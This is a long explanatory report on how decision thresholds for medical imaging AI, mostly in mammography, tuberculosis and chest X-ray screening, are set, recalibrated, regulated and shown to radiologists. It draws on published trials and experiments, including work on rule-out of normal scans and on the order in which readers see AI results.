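If the two periods are comparable, the last change avoided at least 76 tests per 1,000 people and led to about 7 missed cases. It's impossible to be sure, because tuberculosis may have become less common among the people who came, and people below the threshold gave a sample only if they had symptoms.

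A survey team in rural South Africa lowered its threshold instead. According to *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, the team started an older version of CAD4TB at 60, a value from the literature. In a pilot with 1,090 people, a radiologist also looked at X-rays that scored below 60. The team then lowered the threshold to 25, which caught 85% of the abnormal X-rays.

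### One threshold on three mammography machines

The same threshold can also have different effects. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 past mammograms taken on three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, first for all the machines together, which gave 23, and then for each make.

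| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Alert rate at 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Alert rate at own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The software gave lower scores to mammograms from Philips machines, even though radiologists found slightly more cancer among the women examined on them than among the others. The median score for cancers that radiologists had found was 28 on Philips images and 75 on Siemens images. At the shared threshold, the software did not flag 12 of the 33 cancers found on Philips machines.

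Separate thresholds cut the overall alert rate from 18.6% to 12.7% and flagged two more of the cancers that radiologists had found. Most of the reduction in alerts came from the Siemens machines. On the Philips machines, the software flagged about 200 more women and four more cancers, but it still performed worse than on the other machines. No threshold can fix this, because the scores separate cancer from healthy tissue less well on Philips images, and Blum and colleagues suggest that the AI may not be usable with some machines. The separate thresholds probably look a little better than they are, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms, with only 35 cancers on Philips machines and 21 on GE machines.

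Neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that scores differed between machines. A score of 20 is above the best threshold for a Philips machine but far below the best threshold for a Siemens machine. A radiologist who has learned from Siemens images that 20 is usually nothing could dismiss a cancer on a Philips image.

### When the machine's software changes

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists warns of a case in which a routine upgrade to mammography machines tripled the AI's recall rate, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations. That account merges two separate problems. The Scottish group that later tested Mia prospectively did the original study by running an earlier version on 55,916 past examinations, so the software's output didn't affect who was recalled.

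At the vendor's preset threshold, the AI, Mia, flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas radiologists had recalled 5.0%. The vendor then used 16,204 examinations from the site to calculate a local threshold. This revealed that the share of examinations Mia flagged each month rose from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39% after the machines' software was upgraded, although nobody had changed the AI and the radiologists' accuracy was no worse.

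The vendor solved this by setting a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, about 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. On examinations outside the calibration set, the alert rate fell from 48.3% at the preset threshold to 13.0%. Sensitivity for cancers found at screening fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, so the AI flagged 21 fewer cancers and about 16,000 fewer women.

Updating the AI can have a similar effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* reports on a Norwegian-led comparison of two versions of a mammography AI. The older version gave its highest score, 10, to 642 of 737 screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 689. A screening programme that flagged only examinations scoring 10 would have flagged 47 more of these cancers after the update without changing its threshold.

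### Correcting a live setting

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) corrected a threshold while the software was running, as they report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They connected Google's mammography AI to two London screening services, where it analysed new examinations without affecting any woman's care. They had set the threshold for each service using data from about 2016. The table shows the share of women that the AI and the first human reader would each have recalled.

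| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, the team raised both thresholds. It wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the AI to send no more than 2.5 times as many cases to arbitration as two human readers would. The AI just met the first target at service 1, but at service 2 its recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's. The researchers attribute this to newer machines, a change in the readers' habits and a different mix of patients. One of the newer machines was the model used in the Scottish study. In the researchers' own older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on that model and 6.3% of those examined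 on its predecessor.

The team had to use the recall rate because it takes months or years to learn which women have cancer. If a service screens 1,000 women a week, a jump in that rate from 13% to 30% is obvious within days. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would take about 200 cancers before the change and 200 after it, or roughly 25,000 women in each period if 0.8% have cancer. A hospital that monitors only its alert rate will therefore notice too many false alarms long before it notices too many misses.

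*Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes how a service can check updates to the AI by running each new version on a fixed set of test images and comparing the results. This wouldn't have caught the Scottish problem, because upgrading the machines doesn't change images already in the test set. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review, finds that public agencies stress the importance of monitoring but offer little advice on how to do it.

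### Who may change a threshold

Tuberculosis screening programmes choose their own thresholds, and the World Health Organization recommends setting them locally. Hospitals usually have less freedom with other radiology AI. They may be able to switch between settings that the manufacturer has already tested, such as the five operating points of Aidoc's dissection software. If none suits, they generally have to ask the manufacturer. The Scottish researchers, for example, supplied data and the vendor calculated the thresholds. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to contact the vendor when performance changes, since the vendor may need to recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model.

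Regulators restrict how freely hospitals can adjust thresholds because they approve a product based on tests at particular settings. If a hospital set its own threshold, the sensitivity and specificity in the manual would no longer apply, and nobody would have checked the new values. It would also be unclear whether the hospital or the manufacturer was responsible if too much disease was missed at the new setting. Rudolph and colleagues used a pre-commercial system and caution that anyone who applies their method to an approved product must comply with European rules.

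In the United States, manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make changes without a new approval each time. The FDA published its final recommendations for these plans in December 2024. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the manufacturer has to describe how it will collect data and retrain the model, and monitor quality in real use. Such a plan could presumably cover recalibration for a new scanner, but it wouldn't let a hospital choose its own threshold, because the plan binds the manufacturer.

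### How readers should learn of a change

Changing the threshold changes how likely an unflagged woman is to have cancer, even if the screen looks the same. At the vendor's preset threshold, about 1 in 4,700 unflagged women in the Scottish test data had a cancer that screening found. After recalibration, the rate was about three times as high, at about 1 in 1,500. A radiologist who had learned to trust unflagged mammograms at the old setting would have less reason to trust them at the new one.

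British hospitals must keep an inventory of the software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the inventory must record the company, the product, the current version, and the years in which the hospital installed the product and that version. It doesn't have to include the threshold. A hospital could therefore change the threshold from 0.27 to 0.43 without updating the inventory, since the version of the AI would be the same.

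The college recommends retraining staff after significant changes and asking suppliers how they communicate updates. Blum and colleagues want radiologists to know that scores vary between machines. The EU's AI Act also requires hospitals to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* quotes a Spanish radiologist as saying that departments must be able to tell when a system performs poorly on their own patients. This is hard for radiologists who don't know that the system's setting has changed.

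A short notice to radiologists could give the date of the change, the old and new sensitivity and specificity, the expected alert rate, and any machines on which scores mean something different. The alert rate is especially useful because radiologists can check it against what they see. If the expected rate is 13% of mammograms and a radiologist sees flags on 30%, something is wrong. If the hospital displays error rates for each score, it also has to recalculate them. The notice should appear where radiologists read images, since many of them work shifts or from home and miss meetings.

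### Fixed settings or local ones

There are good reasons to keep the manufacturer's tested settings. Good local calibration takes a lot of data. The vendor used 200 confirmed cancers to recalibrate Mia for the Scottish site. A service that screens 10,000 women a year would need about two and a half years to collect that many, and it may have upgraded its machines by then. A single setting is also easier to learn for radiologists who work at several hospitals. Blum and colleagues say that a single threshold may be more practical, despite their results, and suggest that programmes buy the same machine for every site.

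A hospital that adjusts its own threshold in response to complaints alone will probably set it too high, because staff notice false alarms every day but rarely hear about a miss. Teams in Manila and London, which reacted to live referral or recall rates, raised the threshold every time, while teams in Singapore and South Africa lowered it after someone had also examined the unflagged X-rays. Four projects prove little, and the Manila team also had a limited number of tests to give out.

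A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee a fixed operating point, as the Swiss mammograms show, which weakens the case for fixed settings. The manufacturer tested the sensitivity and specificity, and radiologists rely on them, so the threshold sometimes has to change to preserve them.

It therefore makes sense for the manufacturer to define and test the operating points, and for the hospital to use its own scans to check which threshold produces each operating point on each machine. The manufacturer would approve any new threshold, and the hospital would examine a sample of unflagged scans before and after each change. Small hospitals with the same machine and software version could pool their scans, since they are likely to need similar thresholds.

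## Using AI to spare scans a first or second reading

The threshold matters most when unflagged scans get less human attention than flagged ones. Some screening programmes use AI to decide which mammograms need only one reading instead of two, so only one radiologist can catch the software's mistakes on those scans. With rule-out, no radiologist reads the scans the software clears, so there is nobody to catch its mistakes.

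### Counting the cancers that rule-out would lose

Bernstein, Chung, Yala and Baird examined how to choose a rule-out threshold in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, published in February 2026. They used 114,229 past screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They scored each mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year, and calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the low-scoring ones.

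Some of the cancers that the software rules out are ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. The paper therefore defines three false omission rates (FOR):

- **Gross FOR** = cancers ruled out / scans ruled out
- **Net FOR** = cancers ruled out that radiologists had caught / scans ruled out
- **Adjusted net FOR** = (cancers ruled out that radiologists had caught − extra cancers that radiologists would now find among the remaining scans) / scans ruled out

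| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, caught by radiologists | 30 | 141 |
| Gross FOR | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net FOR | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Cancers radiologists had missed among the remaining scans | 129 | 66 |

The higher threshold, which maximises Youden's J, would spare radiologists three-quarters of their reading but miss a fifth of the 716 cancers they had caught. The lower threshold would miss about 4% of them.

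The gross rate can make rule-out look safer than it is. At the 0.05 setting, the rate is 0.12%, slightly below the 0.14% of women who had cancer after a radiologist read their mammogram as normal. But the women the software ruled out were already at low risk. When radiologists read those same mammograms, only 0.05% of the women they cleared had cancer.

### The claim of no extra missed cancers

The paper estimates that a threshold of 0.05 would not increase the number of missed cancers. This estimate uses the adjusted rate and assumes that radiologists would find, among the remaining scans, 30% of the 129 cancers they had previously missed. They would then find about 39 more cancers and miss 30 that they would otherwise have found.

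No radiologist read mammograms under the new arrangement, so the 39 are hypothetical. Bernstein's team says so, describes the true percentage as unknown and also calculates results for 10%, 50% and 70%. If radiologists found only 10% of the 129, screening would miss about 17 more cancers than without AI. They would have to find at least 23% for screening to miss no more cancers than it does without AI.

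That may be difficult, because many missed cancers are barely visible. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, between 26 and 39 of the 129 would have shown such signs, and radiologists would have to find 30. The share could be higher, since Mirai scored these mammograms as riskier.

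At thresholds of 0.12 and above, no improvement by radiologists could make up the loss, because the software rules out more of the cancers they had caught than there are missed cancers left for them to find. At 0.20, the programme would still detect 75 fewer cancers even if radiologists found all 66 of the missed cancers left.

The adjusted rate also leaves out false positives. Radiologists who become more willing to recall women will probably recall more healthy women too, as the paper notes.

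### Why readers might change their behaviour

Simulations of rule-out usually assume that radiologists read the remaining scans as they did before. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, call this the assumption of consistent behaviour. Under this assumption, rule-out can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, because the software removes some correct and some false recalls but adds none.

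Fan and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, expect radiologists to lower their own thresholds in practice, because removing low-risk scans raises the prevalence of disease among those that remain. Higher prevalence justifies a lower threshold for the radiologist as well as the software, as the cost formula in the section on operating points shows. They expect the shift to grow with the share of scans ruled out.

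This supports the direction of the 30% assumption but casts doubt on its size. In the San Francisco data, one mammogram in 132 came from a woman with cancer. Among the mammograms left after rule-out, the ratio is one in 90 at a threshold of 0.05 and one in 45 at 0.20. The shift should therefore be weakest at 0.05, the threshold for which the paper claims no extra missed cancers. A radiologist might not notice the difference between one in 132 and one in 90.

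Fan and colleagues prefer to weigh the extra cancers missed against the false recalls avoided. They use an earlier estimate that American radiologists act as if finding a cancer were 162 times as important as correctly clearing a healthy woman, and apply this weight to an earlier American simulation with 26,540 mammograms. Ruling out 20% of patients lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 90.6% to 89.5% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.3%, which changed the overall benefit little. Ruling out half lowered sensitivity to 82.7% and produced a clear net loss.

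By the same weight, only one of the reported San Francisco thresholds that rule out any scans, 0.02, does more good than harm, and it spares radiologists just 10% of their reading. At 0.05, rule-out would lose 30 cancers and avoid 2,444 false recalls, or about 81 per cancer, half of the 162 required. However, this calculation leaves out the time saved and assumes that radiologists behave consistently. Fan and colleagues regard such a result as a lower bound, since radiologists who adjust sensibly should do better. Bernstein's team objects that weights like 162 are hard to define and justify.

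### Reading a pool that is half cancer

An experiment at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm shows how much readers' judgments can shift. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used old screening mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. Three breast radiologists, who didn't know how many of the women had cancer, read the mammograms in pairs and discussed suspicious cases to reach a consensus. At least six weeks later, they read the same set again with Lunit's software.

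| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the experiment's radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers, about half the number the original readers had missed. But they also wrongly recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, compared with 6 in the original screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and unconsciously lowered their thresholds.

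A gain of that size would more than satisfy the 30% assumption. However, cancer was about 45 times as common in this set as it would be after rule-out at 0.05 in San Francisco. The experiment also used different readers from the original ones, and they had no earlier mammograms or medical history to consult, which may explain some of the false recalls. The results show that readers respond to an enriched pool, but the size of the effect can't be scaled down to predict what a mild enrichment would do.

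In the second round, the readers saw results from AI software whose threshold the researchers had set to match radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening, and this shifted the readers back towards that operating point. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. If a rule-out programme also shows radiologists AI marks based on a threshold meant for the full screening population, the radiologists could therefore lose some of the extra vigilance the programme depends on.

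### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Rule-out saves less work in hospitals, where a much larger share of scans are abnormal. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes how Plesner and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 63% of the X-rays abnormal. The vendor adapted its software to give each X-ray a single score, based on the highest of 85 scores for individual findings.

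The researchers measured how many normal X-rays the software could clear at three fixed sensitivities. The first three columns of the table come from Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. The last column is an estimate based on the sensitivity and the number of abnormal X-rays.

| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | As a share of all X-rays | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake |
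|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9.1% | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 17.5% | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 19.6% | About 25 |

Even at a sensitivity of 98%, about 6% of the X-rays cleared would be abnormal, because abnormal X-rays were so common. Lowering the sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% is also a poor trade-off. It clears only three or four more normal X-rays for each additional abnormal one missed, compared with about 15 when going from 99.9% to 99.0%.

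The severity of the mistakes matters too. A radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether the software or the original report had made it. "Critical" meant that the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check that the doctor already knew, or insist on follow-up imaging. The original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%. With the software set to the same sensitivity, it made critical misses on 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, twice the 1.1% for the reports, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Clinically significant but less urgent misses were about equally common (4.1% for the software and 3.6% for the reports). Plesner suggests that radiologists make fewer critical misses because they know the patient's clinical situation.

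The software matched the radiologists' rate of critical misses at a sensitivity of about 95.4%, so it had fewer critical misses than the reports at all three settings in the table. At every setting, it still missed a faint rib fracture that counted as critical, which was probably its only miss at 99.9%. At 98.0%, it also missed a misplaced catheter and a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but it caught both at 99.0%. The original reports had also missed the fracture and the catheter. But the radiologist had noticed the tumour and sent the patient for a CT scan, so only the tumour would count towards the net false omission rate.

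Another multicentre study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, found that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays and reduce the reporting workload by 15%. It cites earlier estimates of 8–17% and attributes the variation partly to the choice of operating point.

### One reading instead of two in Sweden

These studies all applied AI to scans that radiologists had already read. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each new mammogram. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026.

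The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The vendor had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% of women in the AI group had a mammogram scored 10. A second threshold, at 9.8 on the underlying continuous scale, marked just over 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall women with these mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

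The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
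| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. This is good evidence that dropping most second readings didn't cause a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't show that AI prevents them. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that the reduction wasn't significant but still sees a role for AI-supported reading in future screening.

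Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra detections, since the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of these extra cancers would probably have appeared later anyway. Some may never have caused harm, although the trial found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

The threshold for a second reading determined nearly all of the saving. Had mammograms scoring 8 or 9 also gone to two radiologists, the reduction would have been about 37% instead of 44%, assuming the same number of consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

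| Score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If radiologists in MASAI hadn't read the lowest group at all, they would have skipped 76% of the mammograms and missed 6 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. Skipping a similar share in San Francisco would have missed a fifth of the cancers. Part of the gap may be because Transpara looks for visible signs of cancer while Mirai estimates risk. But six may be an undercount, because only one radiologist read each of these mammograms, after seeing the low score and expecting to find nothing. Two readers who didn't know the score might have found more cancers.

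The trial tested one threshold together with visible scores and AI marks, so its results can't isolate the effect of dropping second readings or show whether a different threshold would have been better.

### The "normal" tag in Germany

The PRAIM study used two thresholds at once. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious ones, a "safety net" alerted radiologists who were about to call the mammogram normal and showed them the suspicious area. Vara had used older German data to set the thresholds so that the tag would cover about 60% of mammograms and the safety net 1.5%. In the study, they covered 56.7% and 1.5%.

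Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the software did not formally spare any scan a reading. But radiologists read the tagged mammograms faster, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and the AI group consisted of mammograms for which at least one of the two readers used it. Some radiologists preferred to use the viewer for tagged mammograms and switched to other software for the rest, so the two groups weren't comparable. After statistical adjustment for this, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). Because the study wasn't randomised, its result depends on that adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers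 to a follow-up after two to three years, which doesn't appear to have been published by December 2026.

They also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged mammograms. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Vara received its European certificate for a similar arrangement in September 2026.

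The calculation combines two features that a hospital could use separately, the safety net and rule-out. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the AI group, and it would work just as well if radiologists also read the mammograms tagged normal. Rule-out would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite a normal tag. It would also have avoided 1,885 false recalls, about 94 for each missed cancer, and spared radiologists from reading nearly 155,000 mammograms. Those benefits may well outweigh the missed cancers, but the safety net's diagnoses shouldn't be counted as a benefit of rule-out.

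The number of lost cancers could also be too low, for the same reason as in MASAI. Among mammograms that the software had classed as normal, radiologists found cancer in about one of every 4,300 in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, and one of every 7,700 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 such cancers instead of 20. Less careful reading of tagged mammograms could explain the difference, but so could chance or the way radiologists chose their viewer. Radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of women with mammograms classed as normal in the AI group than in the control group, which is hard to reconcile with careless reading.

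Alexander Katalinic, who led the study, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for tagged mammograms. Kelly and colleagues used past British mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI for every woman. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%.

### What the readers knew about the sorting

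In MASAI, the radiologists knew a great deal about how the software had sorted the mammograms. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group. Mammograms for single and double reading were in separate worklists, and the software's score appeared in the worklists and next to the images. Marks on suspicious areas were available only for scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists were supposed to turn them on after finishing their own reading.

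Lång and colleagues deliberately used the scores to bias the readers. They hoped that radiologists who knew a woman's risk group would raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones. The readers recalled only 39% of the women marked as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, so they didn't simply follow the software. It's harder to know how the low scores affected them, because a cancer they overlooked would be found only later. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI.

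PRAIM's radiologists could see the normal tag in the worklist before opening a mammogram, and could list the tagged mammograms separately to read them one after another. To limit automation bias, the safety net stayed hidden until they had made their own decision. Their training covered what the tag and the safety net's alert meant. The company updated the AI models three times during the study, and an update can change which mammograms get the tag.

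A radiologist can see from a score or tag which group a mammogram belongs to, but not how many cancers that group contains. A programme could show the number of cancers found in each group at the top of its worklist, along with the number of interval cancers that later appeared among the same women. The interval cancer count matters more for low scores, because a radiologist who has learned to expect no cancer will also find fewer cancers, and the number found will then make the group look safer than it is.

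## When the AI result is shown, and who is blamed for a miss

PRAIM's safety net stayed hidden until radiologists had made their own decision. The timing of a result affects how much harm the software's errors can do. It also seems to affect how people judge a radiologist who misses a disease the AI had flagged.

### Before, during or after the reading

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three ways of reading with AI. In the most automated, the software analyses the images first and the radiologist examines only the regions it picked out. A cancer that scores below the threshold is missed because nobody examines that region, while a false positive takes time to dismiss. The choice of threshold matters a great deal because the radiologist's sensitivity can't exceed the software's. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*,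 a European guide, describes this approach as not yet licensed for clinical work. MASAI used a milder version in which radiologists saw the AI's scores but still read the whole mammogram.

In concurrent reading, the AI results are on the screen while the radiologist reads. If the AI fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist can overlook it too, as in the experiment by Taib's group. False marks can also mislead radiologists. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening studies, found that concurrent AI raised radiologists' sensitivity for nodules needing action by 5 to 13 percentage points and lowered their specificity by 3 to 6 points.

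Concurrent reading is usually faster, but the time saved depends on the number of marks. In Taib's experiment, mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read and those with none took 25, according to AuntMinnie. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* reports that a randomised trial of 911 adults in Seoul found no time saving. A radiologist who reads this way needs to know the operating point throughout the read, to judge both the marks and the unmarked areas.

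The third way is to hide the result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. A false negative then does little damage, because the radiologist has already finished searching the image. A false positive makes the radiologist reopen a finished case and defend the first opinion or change it. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of lung nodule studies, found that showing the result second lengthened reading time, whereas showing it during the reading shortened it. In the two studies that compared these approaches, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when the AI came second. The operating point matters mainly when a flag contradicts the radiologist, who then has to decide how seriously to take the flag.

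The formula for the reader's sensitivity shows how much each approach depends on the threshold. As before, suppose radiologists reading alone find 85% of the cancers the AI would flag and 71% of those it would not. With the AI result on the screen, they find 90% of the flagged cancers and 39% of the unflagged ones. When the AI result is shown only after they have read the images, their sensitivity depends on how often they accept a correct flag on a cancer they had missed.

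| When the result appears | Reader's sensitivity if the AI's is 90% | If the AI's is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before, and only flagged regions are read | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| During the reading | 84.9% | 79.8% |
| After, with one in ten such flags accepted | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| After, with one in three accepted | 88.1% | 86.2% |

If a higher threshold lowered the AI's sensitivity by ten points, the reader's sensitivity would fall by nine points in the first row but by less than two in the last. Showing the result late therefore protects patients from a badly chosen threshold. But it beats concurrent reading at 90% only if radiologists are willing to change their minds at least one time in ten.

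### "Who Goes First?"

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested that willingness in 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the pet healthcare company Mars. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven participants saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked to reveal the results, and could then revise their answers. Both groups saw a confidence score for every finding, and a red triangle if the score reached 0.6. The study treated the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

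| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that participants called present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that participants called present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 s | 139 s |
| Images for which participants found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

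*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree.

Participants who saw the AI result first followed it more, whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy was barely higher (91% versus 90%). The effect came mostly from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, participants agreed with 67% of flags in one group and 65% in the other.

The threshold itself influenced the readers. Participants who saw the AI from the start called 20% of findings present when the score was just below 0.6, and 48% when it was just above. Scores of 0.59 and 0.61 are practically the same evidence, and participants could see the scores, but only the higher one came with a triangle. In the other group, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Those participants hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the findings. The triangle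 probably explains why the rise was about 13 points larger in the first group.

The participants who gave their opinion before seeing the AI result revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. The published percentages imply that they accepted about one in ten flags on findings they had called absent. That is roughly the break-even rate in the mammography example, though the flags they accepted may have been more accurate than those they rejected. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they called a finding present and the AI had not flagged it, they would have asked for a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group.

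This was a small study, and Fogliato and colleagues chose X-rays on which radiologists tend to disagree. The accuracy differences are well within the margin of error, even though they used a looser significance threshold than usual (0.1 rather than 0.05). They also had no group without AI. The similar reading times are surprising, but times varied so much between participants that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

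### Later experiments on reading order

Pathologists seem to be just as reluctant to change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they assessed tissue images before seeing the AI's suggestion. They performed better with AI overall but resisted suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even correct ones. Automation bias still occurred at a rate of about 7%, so recording an opinion first doesn't prevent it entirely.

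*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial among clinicians who weren't radiologists, compared consulting AI first with consulting it second. Those who consulted it first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored significantly higher than the AI-second group, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored 87%, and showing its result second is a disadvantage if the AI is more accurate than a clinician who ignores it.

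*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is closer to radiology practice but addresses a different question. Four radiologists acted as second readers of 220 women's mammograms, and the researchers randomly varied whether the first opinion came from AI or from another radiologist. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. Even so, an AI first reader would have led to more recalls at normal screening prevalence (20.8% of women, compared with 16.8%). The AI's operating point explains at least part of this, since its specificity was 79.5% and the human first readers' was 84.5%. Second readers saw an earlier opinion in both arms, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better if they had read the mammogram before seeing it.

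Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes how the teleradiology company vRad already uses software to compare the AI's output with each report after the radiologist has signed it. If they differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back, but the original reader decides whether to amend the report. The AI therefore can't influence the first reading, and the second radiologist deals with many false flags that the original reader would otherwise see. The company designed the programme around five diagnoses that are especially costly in court when missed, including brain haemorrhage and aortic dissection.

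### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

In medical negligence cases, liability generally depends on whether the doctor met the standard of care. Radiologists are responsible for their interpretation whether or not they rely on AI, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*. Overruling an AI flag doesn't prove that a radiologist was careless, but a jury may treat it as evidence of carelessness.

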